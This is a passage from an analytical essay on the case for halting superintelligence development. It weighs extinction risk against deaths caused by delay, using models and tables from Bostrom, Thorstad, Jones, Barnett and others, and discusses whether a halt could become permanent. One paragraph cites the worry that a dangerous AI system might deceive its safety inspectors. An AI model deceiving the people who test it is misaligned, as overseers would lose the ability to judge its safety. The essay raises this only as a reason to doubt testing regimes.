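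The extreme case is Bostrom's 2003 claim that reducing risk by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay. Taken literally, it would require people to accept a halt longer than our species has existed for a fairly small gain in safety. Many people who want a halt would probably refuse that trade.

They can refuse it and still support a halt. Bostrom's figure is the longest delay that would be better than no delay, which can be far longer than the best delay. Suppose a halt could eventually cut the risk by 10 percentage points, and every five years achieves half of the remaining reduction. Suppose also that a good future lasts a fixed number of equally valuable years, and each year of delay removes one. The next table shows the best length for a halt and the length beyond which it is worse than no halt.

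| Years of good future that count | Best length of halt | Worse than no halt after |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | none | at once |
| 100 | about 2 years | 5 years |
| 200 | about 7 years | about 18 years |
| 1,000 | about 19 years | 100 years |
| 1 billion | about 119 years | 100 million years |

With bounded stakes, the argument can still support a halt of a few years or a couple of decades, but not an arbitrarily long one. Even someone who counts a billion years has no reason to halt for millions of years, because on these assumptions almost all the gain in safety comes within the first few decades. The last row applies only to a rather extreme person, who after a century would still prolong the halt to reduce risk by about one in a billion a year.

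People might treat the stakes as bounded because they ignore the small chance of a vast future, as Monton would. They might also think that the value of extra lives has an upper limit, and accept the odd results that Beckstead and Thomas describe. Or they might discount later years, and a rate of 1% a year gives roughly the same answer as the 100-year row. The table also treats the years of a halt as worthless. If an ordinary year were worth half as much as a year with advanced AI, each year of halt would lose half as much value, and the answers for 100 years would become those for 200.

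The weakest part of the case for a short halt is its estimate of the safety gain. If a halt cut the risk by one point instead of ten, someone who counts 200 years would find no length worthwhile, because even the first year would lose more than it gained. Someone who counts a billion years would still halt for most of a century. If the stakes are bounded, supporters must therefore show that a halt would achieve something substantial, which seems fair.

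### Thorstad on the value of the future

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that even people who care about the whole future should not assume it is astronomically valuable. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he challenges the common view that reducing existential risk matters more if the risk is high. In a simple version of his model, humanity faces a constant risk r of extinction in each century, and each century it survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r.

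If the risk is 20% a century, humanity can expect four more centuries. Removing the risk for this century alone raises that to five, a gain of one century's worth of value. If the risk is 1%, the expectation rises from 99 centuries to 100, which is the same gain. Making this century safe is therefore worth no more to someone who thinks the world is very dangerous than to an optimist, because the pessimist expects another danger to end humanity soon afterwards.

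Suppose a halt cuts this century's risk from 20% to 10% and leaves the risk in later centuries at 20%. The gain is about 50 years' worth of value, so a ten-year halt would easily be worth the delay, but a century-long halt would not. Under Bostrom's assumptions, the same ten-point cut would justify a halt of 100 million years.

Supporters can reply that the danger is temporary. If humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence, later risks might be very low, perhaps because AI that people control would protect them from other threats. If the risk in each later century were 0.01%, humanity could expect to last roughly 10,000 more centuries, and cutting the present risk by ten percentage points would add about 1,000 centuries in expectation. Thorstad calls the view that we live in an unusually dangerous period the "time of perils" hypothesis, and he doubts that the evidence for it is strong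 enough. Supporters who rely on it also have to believe that AI will bring great safety, which is awkward, though not contradictory, for people who want to stop AI.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* criticises Thorstad on other grounds. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds the two figures equally credible should end up much closer to Ng's. At 0.1% a year humanity can expect about 1,000 more years, and at 0.01%, the most Ng would accept, about 10,000. The average is 5,500 years, equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.018% a year. The paper also argues that most existential risks would not cause extinction, so they cannot justify discounting the future in the same way.

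Thorstad's *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024) raises a further objection. Writers often claim a small reduction in humanity's total risk over its whole future, but that reduction also requires people to survive every later century. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep its average risk below about two in a million per century. A halt of a few decades cannot guarantee that, so its supporters should claim credit only for the years it makes safer. This weakens the case for very long halts much more than the case for short ones.

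### Losses without a limit

Some arguments for precaution use infinite expected losses. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman derived a "dismal theorem". He assumed that people have little data on how badly the climate could change, so the probabilities they assign to outcomes fall slowly as the outcomes get more extreme, which statisticians call a fat tail. He also assumed that the harm from lost consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. On those assumptions, the expected loss is infinite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer.

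For example, suppose that each tenfold fall in consumption is ten times as bad as the one before. If each fall is also a tenth as likely, every step adds about the same amount to the expected loss, and the total grows without limit. If each fall is a hundredth as likely, the total stays finite. Whether the expected loss is finite therefore depends on how quickly the probabilities shrink for extreme falls, and nobody has data on those.

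Weitzman recognised that putting a finite value on the survival of humanity removes the infinity, but the result then depends heavily on the value chosen. William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, including sufficiently fat tails and an extreme aversion to very low consumption. People with that aversion would give up nearly everything to avoid the slightest chance of ruin from any cause, which nobody does.

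Weitzman's theorem adds little to the case for a halt. Extinction is a single worst outcome, so its expected loss is its probability times V, which is finite if V is finite. If V is infinite, Manson's objection applies again, because a halt that ended in catastrophe would be infinitely bad too.

Weitzman's reasoning about uncertainty is more useful than the infinite expected loss he derives from it. Someone with little evidence should not treat the worst outcomes as impossible just because their best guess is mild. If a person thinks the risk from AI is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, the average is about 10%, and nearly all of it comes from the higher figure. This is a reason to take the danger seriously that doesn't rely on tiny probabilities.

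## What does delay cost people alive today?

If superintelligence could cure diseases and slow ageing, some people who would have lived long enough to benefit would die during a halt. A short halt may still be justified, even without counting the value of a vast future. The deaths matter most on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. An impersonal view also counts people who may exist in the future, so on that view the loss from extinction would far outweigh even tens of millions of deaths.

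### How much safety would a year have to buy?

About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom points out in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the eight billion people alive. If superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, a one-year halt has to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as are lost during the delay. A ten-year halt has to cut the risk by nearly 8 points.

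This is a much harder test than the one in the 2024 LessWrong calculation, where the expected gain from waiting 66 years was 20 points. At 0.8 points a year, a wait that long would need a gain of about 51 points. The same delay looks terrible if only people now living count, even though it looks well worthwhile when V includes a trillion Earths.

But the figure of 0.8 points assumes that superintelligence would prevent every death, including those from accidents, murder and war. If it prevented half of them, the break-even gain would be about 0.4 points. A 20% risk of catastrophe would also lower the figure by a fifth, because superintelligence would prevent no deaths if it went wrong. Slow delivery of new treatments makes less difference than one might expect, because a year's halt delays every later step by a year too.

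Counting lives also treats the death of a 90-year-old as equal to the death of a child. That is reasonable if both would otherwise have lived for centuries. If AI would instead give each dying person only ten more years, a one-year halt would mean losing 620 million years of life. Extinction would take about 50 years from each of eight billion people, or 400 billion years in total, so the break-even gain falls to about 0.16 percentage points. How much delay harms people alive today therefore depends heavily on whether superintelligence would greatly extend life or just improve medicine.

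### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom thinks developing AI is more like a dangerous operation for severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. Without surgery, the patient will probably live for some months, with a small but rising chance of dying each day. Surgery carries a much higher chance of dying immediately, but offers many healthier years if it succeeds. A sensible patient would also ask whether a better surgeon might soon be available.

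He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes that the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live for about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a longer life expectancy when

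(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The limit would still be as high as 33% if AI added only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40.

The calculation uses an average, which doesn't show who gets the extra years. If only one person in a hundred received the new treatments, the average would rise from 40 years to about 54, and a launch with a risk of up to 25% would still pass, even though the other 99 would take that risk without gaining any extra years.

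The comparison between launching superintelligence and never launching it counts against a permanent halt, at least for someone who accepts the assumptions. But few supporters of a halt want to rule out superintelligence for good, and the comparison doesn't help decide whether to launch this year or in ten years, when launching might be safer.

### How long should people wait?

Bostrom's next model asks when to launch. People die at a rate m<sub>0</sub> before the launch and at a lower rate m<sub>1</sub> after a successful one. The chance that a launch kills everyone starts at p<sub>0</sub> and falls by a fixed fraction each year as safety research advances. If that fraction is g, the continuous rate of improvement is r = −ln(1 − g). The launch date that gives people alive today the most expected years of life is

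t* = (1/r) ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r)/(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once.

A life expectancy of 40 years gives m<sub>0</sub> = 0.025, and one of 1,400 years gives m<sub>1</sub> ≈ 0.000714. If safety research cuts the remaining risk by 20% a year, r is about 0.223. The best wait is then about 3.2 years if the risk starts at 20% and about 7.3 years if it starts at 50%. If the risk starts at 5%, there is no reason to wait.

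The formula amounts to waiting until the launch risk falls to (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(m<sub>0</sub> + r), which is about 10% with these numbers, and then launching. Above that level, another year of research saves more expected life than is lost to ordinary deaths that year, and below it, research saves less than is lost.

Even when waiting is best, the gain is small. With a starting risk of 20%, launching immediately gives an expected 1,120 years of life, and waiting 3.2 years gives about 1,169. About 8% of people would die during the wait, which offsets most of the improvement in safety. Waiting too long also reduces life expectancy only slightly, since a ten-year wait still gives about 1,076 years.

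The assumed death rate is more doubtful. An m<sub>0</sub> of 0.025 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but the same paper's figure of 62 million deaths a year is only about 0.8% of the world's population. The rates differ because Bostrom picked a constant rate that gives an average of 40 more years of life, whereas most people are fairly young and will die later, when they are old. The relevant rate for deciding whether to wait one more year is the share of people who would die in that year.

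The next table applies the same rule to people with different death rates. The ages are rough and refer to rich countries, and safety research again cuts the remaining risk by 20% a year.

| Chance of dying in the next year | Launch once the risk falls to | Wait if the risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (mid-eighties) | 31% | none |
| 2.5% (early seventies, and the average in the model) | 10% | 3.2 years |
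| 0.8% (the actual world average) | 3% | 8.4 years |
| 0.2% (about 40) | 0.6% | 16 years |
| 0.07% (early twenties) | 0% | until they are older |

With the actual world average death rate, the best wait is about eight years instead of three when the risk starts at 20%, and 12.5 years instead of 7.3 when it starts at 50%. Even a starting risk of 5% justifies a wait of about two years. These waits are slightly too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. But the correction seems important, since the model usually supports a short pause and could now support one lasting most of a decade.

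The last row shows how much people's interests differ. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that everyone would have after a successful launch, so they lose no expected life by waiting a year. Bostrom says that the old, the sick and the poor should usually prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

The results also depend on how fast research makes AI safer. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice in the original model is to launch at once, because people would die during the wait while safety barely improved. Supporters of a halt therefore need to expect fairly quick progress in safety, unless the risk is so high that launching would be worse than never having superintelligence.

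### Discounting, caution and the worst off

Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. The table below gives some of his results when safety research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it. The second column is the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching. The waits are based on the 2.5% death rate he uses, so they are probably too short.

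| Assumption | Highest risk, now or never | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count 3% less per year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life is twice as good after a launch | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People dislike gambling with their lives | between 50% and 80% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

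Discounting makes the biggest difference when the choice is between launching now and never launching. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life count as only about 33, and 40 years count as about 18. In that choice, someone who discounts at this rate would refuse to launch if the risk were above 44%.

Discounting the future can also favour an earlier launch. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, an impatient person wants the improvement soon. A doubling in quality of life is enough to make them prefer an immediate launch when the starting risk is 20%.

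The last row takes into account that an extra decade probably matters more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, although it wouldn't change their life expectancy. This adjustment lengthens the waits but still permits large risks. In the 50% case with 10% yearly progress, the launch goes ahead at a risk of about 21%.

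Bostrom also considers prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worst off deserve extra weight. This favours an earlier launch, because people who are poor or ill have less to lose and may not survive a long wait. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average.

One way of deciding who is worst off would reverse this. If a full life lasts about 70 years and later years add little, then the old have already had their share, and the young would lose the most from a launch that kills everyone. People who accept this view should want a much longer wait. Bostrom rejects it, arguing that people undervalue years after 70 because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at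 most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

His reply seems right about patients who already want to live longer. It is less clear that the poor would gain most in practice. That would require new treatments to reach them, and many existing treatments still don't. If rich people received life extension decades earlier, giving priority to the worst off might support a longer wait, because poor people would face the risk as soon as everyone else but benefit much later.

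### Whose lives, and whose decision?

The most critical response came from Häggström, who objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper leaves out the collective consent he had already called for. A patient chooses whether to have an operation, but most of the people a failed launch would kill have had no such choice. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before a launch.

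Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people want. If an ordinary person were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he expects they would say less than 1% or just be baffled. He considers it paternalistic to reply that people are confused about their own interests, and he will not accept such paternalism when the stakes are so high.

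Häggström's third complaint is about Bostrom's choice of subject. Bostrom says the paper covers only people alive today and leaves the impersonal analysis for later. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can disown the conclusions whenever someone objects. He argues that a writer is responsible for choosing which question to answer first, especially if there may not be time for the other one.

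In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom answered similar criticism. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that he endorses it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is useful. On consent, he said that the patient also makes the final decision about surgery, and that analysing the options can help whoever decides. These answers defend the calculation reasonably well, but they are a weaker defence of sentences in the paper that call surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only on a person-affecting view.

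Someone with a terminal illness might reasonably object if a majority voted to halt AI rather than launch it. But a failed launch would kill everyone who voted against it, while a halt would leave most of its opponents alive to campaign to lift it.

### What people want besides a longer life

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit makes a different objection, which does not depend on who decides. He thinks the model combines two assumptions that few people hold together. It counts only existing people, and only how long and how well they live. But existing people also want their children to have happy lives and the world to continue, and some want to live in a world they understand. A view that counted all their wishes would give weight to humanity's survival even if it gave none to unborn people.

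Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to wait longer, but concern for elderly parents is a reason to launch sooner, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. He accepts that a wish for the world not to end matters, but thinks it belongs in the impersonal analysis he set aside. He also suggests that AI could explain the world to people better than anyone does now.

The second reply is a large concession. If most people alive today want humanity to survive them, a catastrophe would also harm them by thwarting that wish. Leaving out this harm brings the model closer to describing what people would choose if they were entirely selfish.

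Most people seem to care somewhat about humanity's future, but nobody knows how many years of their own life they would give up for it. One participant in the discussion pointed out that birth rates are falling and that voters give far more attention to their own lives than to the distant future. He cited *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert et al., 2019), which found that people do not judge extinction to be uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. The same study found that more people did so when prompted to think about the long-term consequences.

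People alive today might accept a much longer delay even if they cared only a little about future generations. One reader of Bostrom's paper reran its timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy to protect future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the purely selfish plan is to launch advanced AI after eight months, with an expected 1,120 years of life. People who accept 1,008 years would wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. In every case the reader reran, people willing to give up half their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years.

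This happens because the curve of expected life is nearly flat around its peak. Waiting somewhat longer than the best time shortens each person's expected life only slightly, and it removes much of the risk to everyone who comes later. The result depends on the model's very long lifespans, since someone who expects to live for centuries can give up a tenth of that time with little hardship. In practice the sacrifice is also unequal, because the 10% is an average across people who die during the wait and people who lose nothing.

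### A 97% chance that all die, or a certainty that 97% die

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also be the expected fraction of humanity that dies when someone launches superintelligence. The same reader thinks that this undermines the argument. Consider two launches:

1. There is a 97% chance that everyone dies, and a 3% chance that everyone lives for another 1,400 years.
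2. It is certain that 97% of people die, and that the other 3% live for another 1,400 years.

A launch that certainly kills 97% of people and a launch that gambles with everyone's life each give the average person 42 expected years. That is more than the 40 they would have without a launch, so the simple model favours either one over no launch. But almost everyone would regard the first launch as monstrous. Someone who cares even slightly about the future should think the gamble is even worse, because it will probably leave nobody to rebuild. So it is hard to see how the gamble could be acceptable if the certain deaths are not.

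Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy on the stated assumptions, and was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models include more factors. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. Some people also object to inequality between those who live and those who die, which is greatest when the deaths are certain.

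The reader replied that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launch in the timing model comes when the risk is still 32%. A policy that certainly killed a third of humanity so that the rest could live longer would also appal most people.

Bostrom's distinction between killing people and letting technology advance gives him a partial defense, though it is strongest for someone who merely fails to stop a company and weakest for the company that launches. The objection does not prove that the gamble is wrong. A person choosing only for themselves has the same chance of dying in both cases and might have no reason to prefer one. But an AI company or a government chooses for everybody, and expected years of life don't measure whether anyone survives.

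The model also assigns a failed launch a value of zero, which may be too high or too low. Another commenter pointed out that an AI controlled by a few powerful people could leave others alive in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

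### Are there other ways to save the people who would die?

Delay does less harm to people alive today if medicine improves during the halt, perhaps with the help of existing AI systems. If better medicine halved the average death rate in the timing model to 1.25% a year, the justified wait at a starting risk of 20% would be about 6.2 years instead of 3.2.

Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when the risk was minimal. One critic complained that he models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The complaint seems fair, because his main estimate would favour waiting longer if it allowed a reasonable chance of slower ageing without superintelligence.

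Some critics also suggested cryonics, which preserves bodies or brains at very low temperatures in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it worked, people who died during a halt would not be lost. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that present methods preserve enough for revival, but hardly anyone signs up, and he expects severe social obstacles. He is more hopeful about medicine for ageing, though he says progress has been slow and making treatments available worldwide would be hard. Neither can be counted on to remove the harm of delay within a few years.

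### How much risk is prosperity worth?

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of deploying superintelligence against the risk that some other catastrophe happens first. The best time to deploy in this model is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the yearly risk of another catastrophe. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

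Binder also warns that people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk than humanity as a whole, because their yearly chance of dying is much higher than humanity's yearly chance of going extinct from other causes. Suppose that safety research removes 20% of the remaining AI risk each year. If the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, humanity should wait until the risk from AI falls to about 0.4%. A selfish individual with a 2.5% chance of dying each year should launch at about 10%. Cheaper safety methods therefore do not always make the world safer, since a selfish developer may respond by launching sooner.

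In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year it runs. He assumes that a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption. At first, AI is worth using, because the gain is worth 10% of a year's consumption and the expected loss from the risk is worth 6%. As people get richer, they value staying alive more compared with further consumption, and they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

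How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds as much well-being as the last. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, it adds a quarter as much.

| γ | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction over that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
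| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

Whether a society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or stop within a few years therefore depends on a single number, γ, that nobody can measure precisely. If γ is 2 or more, wealth alone cannot justify a large risk. When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7 in Jones's units, so a society should not accept more than about a 14% chance of extinction in a single gamble to get it.

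Longer life changes this, because extra healthy years lose value more slowly than extra consumption. If AI also doubled everyone's remaining lifespan, the limit in the same example would rise from 14% to about 57%, assuming that people do not discount later years. Bostrom likewise reads Jones as finding that lower mortality greatly increases the tolerable risk. The case for hurrying therefore depends mostly on what AI would do for medicine. Someone who expects AI mainly to make the world richer has much less reason to object to a halt.

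Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach more cautious conclusions than Bostrom in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They compare total well-being in scenarios ranging from extinction to abundance for everyone. They find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in AI safety, and that in some cases a typical person would prefer never to develop AI that can replace all human labour. Much of the disagreement probably comes from their emphasis on growth rather than lifespan, which is Bostrom's focus.

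People could also reduce the risk by spending money instead of delaying AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a death risk of roughly 0.3%. US regulators commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk can be worthwhile even if people give no weight to future generations.

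If 0.8% of the population die because a one-year halt delays superintelligence that would have saved them, the halt costs about $80,000 a person at the same prices, and only a similar fall in the risk from AI would make up for it. Spending on safety research does not have that cost, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today should want governments to spend far more on it before they consider a long halt. Money can't replace time completely, because some research has to wait for earlier results. But if extra spending made AI safer faster during a halt, the halt would be shorter and fewer people would die before it ended.

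## Can a halt be undone?

Every estimate so far of the losses from delay assumes that the halt ends. Premise 3 depends on this assumption, because the loss is limited to delay only if development later resumes. Lifting a mistaken halt would undo some losses but not others, although supporters often call such a halt reversible.

A temporary halt would only delay some benefits. If superintelligence would have cured Alzheimer's disease in 2035 and a halt moves the cure to 2045, patients in 2045 still get it. People who die of the disease in between do not, and no later decision can make up for that. If the halt never ends, everyone now alive and every later generation loses the benefits.

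On a person-affecting view, even a short halt does permanent harm, and supporters of a halt can argue only that losing some people is less final than losing everyone. On an impersonal view, a long halt is still fairly clearly more reversible than a catastrophe. That difference is in doubt only if the halt might last forever, because halting by mistake and continuing by mistake would then both be permanent.

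### How a halt could become permanent

Suppose a treaty halts frontier training and its members vote every five years on whether to lift the halt. The next table shows how long the halt would last under three assumptions about those votes.

| Chance of lifting the halt at each vote | In force after 25 years | In force after 100 years | Never lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% every time | 24% | 0.3% | 0% |
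| 5% every time | 77% | 36% | 0% |
| 25% at first, halving each time | 59% | 58% | 58% |

If the chance of lifting a halt is the same every year, someone will eventually lift it, however small that chance is. A halt can last forever only if the chance keeps shrinking quickly. The risk of a permanent halt therefore depends on whether halting would itself make the halt harder to lift.

The institutions that enforce a halt might make it hard to undo. A worldwide halt needs inspectors, monitoring centres and an agency to run them, all of which would lose their purpose if it ended. Officials would be blamed for a catastrophe if they wrongly lifted the halt, but hardly anyone would blame them for cures that were never invented if they wrongly extended it. People who feared losing their jobs to AI would also have reasons to keep the ban.

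Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a political movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence than if officials adopt it for technical reasons. This is a problem for campaigners, because it is hard to see how they could get a worldwide halt without such a movement.

In the 2023 debate about pausing AI, Matthew Barnett described a feedback loop that could also prolong a halt. If chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody trains larger models, lifting the halt could cause a sudden jump in what AI can do, known as an overhang. Voters who expect the jump have a reason to extend the halt, and extending it makes the eventual jump larger.

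Whether a halt can be undone probably depends most on how many developers remain outside it. Bostrom compares three cases. A company that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead to work on safety, but its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer. A tightly enforced worldwide prohibition carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because development could not continue in any country. Supporters want a worldwide halt because a national one would leave the danger in place, but covering every country also removes the competition that would normally end a halt.

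### Always a little longer

A halt might also continue because nobody ever thinks today is the right day to end it. In a footnote to his 2026 paper, Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. People often discount the near future far more steeply than the distant future, so when the launch date arrives they may postpone it, then postpone it again when the new date comes.

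A halt can be extended again and again even if each decision-maker is consistent. Suppose the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, and so would personally do better to wait a few decades. By the time those decades have passed, others have replaced them and have the same reason to wait.

The timing model from the discussion of delay shows when a halt would go on forever. With a 20% starting risk, people aged about 40 would launch after 16 years, but people in their early twenties would wait until they were older. A committee whose members were always in their early twenties would therefore never launch. If ordinary medicine gave everyone the death rate of a 20-year-old, every committee would make the same choice.

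That result is based only on length of life. Bostrom points out that even if people stopped dying, it could still be best to launch superintelligence before very long if it would make life much better, people are somewhat impatient, and safety keeps improving.

He also expects competition between several developers to prevent endless postponement. He is more concerned about a single dominant actor, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. A treaty could limit that discretion by fixing a date. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, mainly by slowing research and requiring more openness from companies. With a fixed date, people who want to prolong the delay have to win the vote, rather than those who want to end it. But the date might arrive before anyone knows how to proceed safely.

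### Barnett's case that an indefinite pause is likely

Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%, meaning legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. Such a pause could eventually end, so his estimate is not the chance of a permanent one.

He described three ways it could happen. Governments might ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They might extend a pause they had intended to be short. Or they might permit AI in principle but set requirements too strict for anyone to meet.

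Barnett's main reason for expecting extensions is close to one of Häggström's worries about testing, that a dangerous system might deceive its inspectors. If so, developers who must prove safety will not manage it in six months, and Barnett doubted that they could in decades. This seems a sound objection to a strict burden of proof, but a weaker one to a halt that ends when the estimated risk falls below some level. Governments would need estimates they could trust for that kind of halt.

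Another part of Barnett's essay is in tension with this. He compared AI to tax havens, which survive because each country gains by refusing to cooperate, and he thought the gains from advanced AI would be much larger. The price of computing has historically halved every two or three years, so even if a ban made hardware ten times as expensive, the price would return to its original level within about a decade. He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would probably need a global police state. But if a long halt is that hard to maintain, it is also unlikely to become permanent by accident. Barnett accepted that his argument could count against either the feasibility or the desirability of an indefinite pause, but it can't count fully against both.

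AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues, in response to Barnett and others, that ordinary institutions can stop a technology for a long time without a police state. It says that to last 1,000 years, an institution has to persuade each new generation that it is worth keeping, and that one that uses less force and has more public support may do this better. If so, people who worry that a halt would be permanent should look less at how many inspectors a treaty provides for and more at what children would learn about AI while the treaty was in force.

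### Is never building advanced AI a catastrophe?

Some people who give great weight to the long-run future argue that a permanent halt would be nearly as bad as extinction. Suppose that humanity never builds advanced AI and lives on Earth for another 100,000 years at about today's level of well-being, until a supervolcano or asteroid kills everyone. If humanity has by then achieved a billionth of the value it could have, the difference between this outcome and extinction today is tiny compared with the value lost.

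The argument assumes that humanity cannot settle space, or protect itself from disasters over very long periods, without advanced AI. Its supporters admit that this is a claim about probability. AI Impacts is more hopeful about progress in other fields, such as fusion and space travel. The asteroid is also a poor example because the existential risk from asteroids is small, about one in a million per century by the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate.

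The length of time involved is a greater difficulty. A halt put to a vote every five years would face 20,000 votes in 100,000 years. If each vote had a one-in-1,000 chance of lifting the halt, the halt would have about a two-in-a-billion chance of surviving them all. For it to last that long, the chance of lifting it would have to fall almost to zero and stay there for many times longer than recorded history. People would also have to remain able to detect and prevent violations throughout.

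A halt lasting centuries is easier to imagine than a permanent one, and it might still end badly. Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about one in 30 per century. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of such a catastrophe during a 1,000-year halt would be about 29%, though advanced AI might not have prevented it. AI Impacts quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks that without AI there is at least a 50% chance of death or severe decline within a century, compared with about a 20% chance that AI destroys the world. AI Impacts thinks the risk from his specific worries is nowhere near 50%. Alexander favours short, carefully designed pauses because he thinks they could make AI much safer without adding much to the other dangers.

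Barnett raised a problem for very long halts. Bostrom's 2003 argument assumes that people who resumed development after a million years would build a civilisation as good as the one we would build. But someone who fears that small errors in an AI's values would ruin the future should also worry about human values changing over such a period. This seems a minor concern for a halt of a few decades, since values change over decades with or without a halt.

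### The exits that supporters propose

Most supporters do not want a permanent halt, and several have said how theirs would end. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would in principle allow a halt to end once there is scientific consensus and public support. But the signatories did not say who would decide that scientists agree, and a few determined sceptics might prevent agreement for a long time. Requiring public support also lets stigma directly affect when the halt ends.

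Some supporters answered Barnett that they want lasting restrictions on dangerous systems but would allow any type of AI that experts conclude is safe. Governments already regulate many technologies indefinitely without abandoning them. *Can a technology really be stopped?* points out that American companies cannot enrich uranium without government oversight, and that every US state requires a licensing exam for hairdressers. Permanent restrictions of the kind these supporters want would still allow superintelligence if somebody found a safe way to build it.

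Yudkowsky and Soares are the clearest that a halt needs an exit. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another online companion to their book, they answer no. They expect that researchers will eventually find cheaper ways to build AI, or that someone will evade the ban. They also think a permanent halt would be a poor choice even if it were possible, because humanity's descendants should be free to explore the stars. They would prefer to use the halt to give biotechnology time to make people much more intelligent, until some can build superintelligence safely on the first attempt.

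If this is the only way to end the halt, it would have to last for decades, since children with enhanced intelligence would need 20 years or more to become researchers. Ending it would also depend on a technology that governments have already restricted. Many countries prohibit editing the genes of embryos that will be brought to birth, and the Chinese researcher who did it was arrested. Alexander thinks that genetic enhancement is "even more bannable" than AI. Governments cautious enough to halt AI might well refuse to permit enhanced children. Yudkowsky and Soares say that other routes are possible, but supporters of a halt who worry that it would be permanent would want to know what they are.

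### What happened to other restricted technologies

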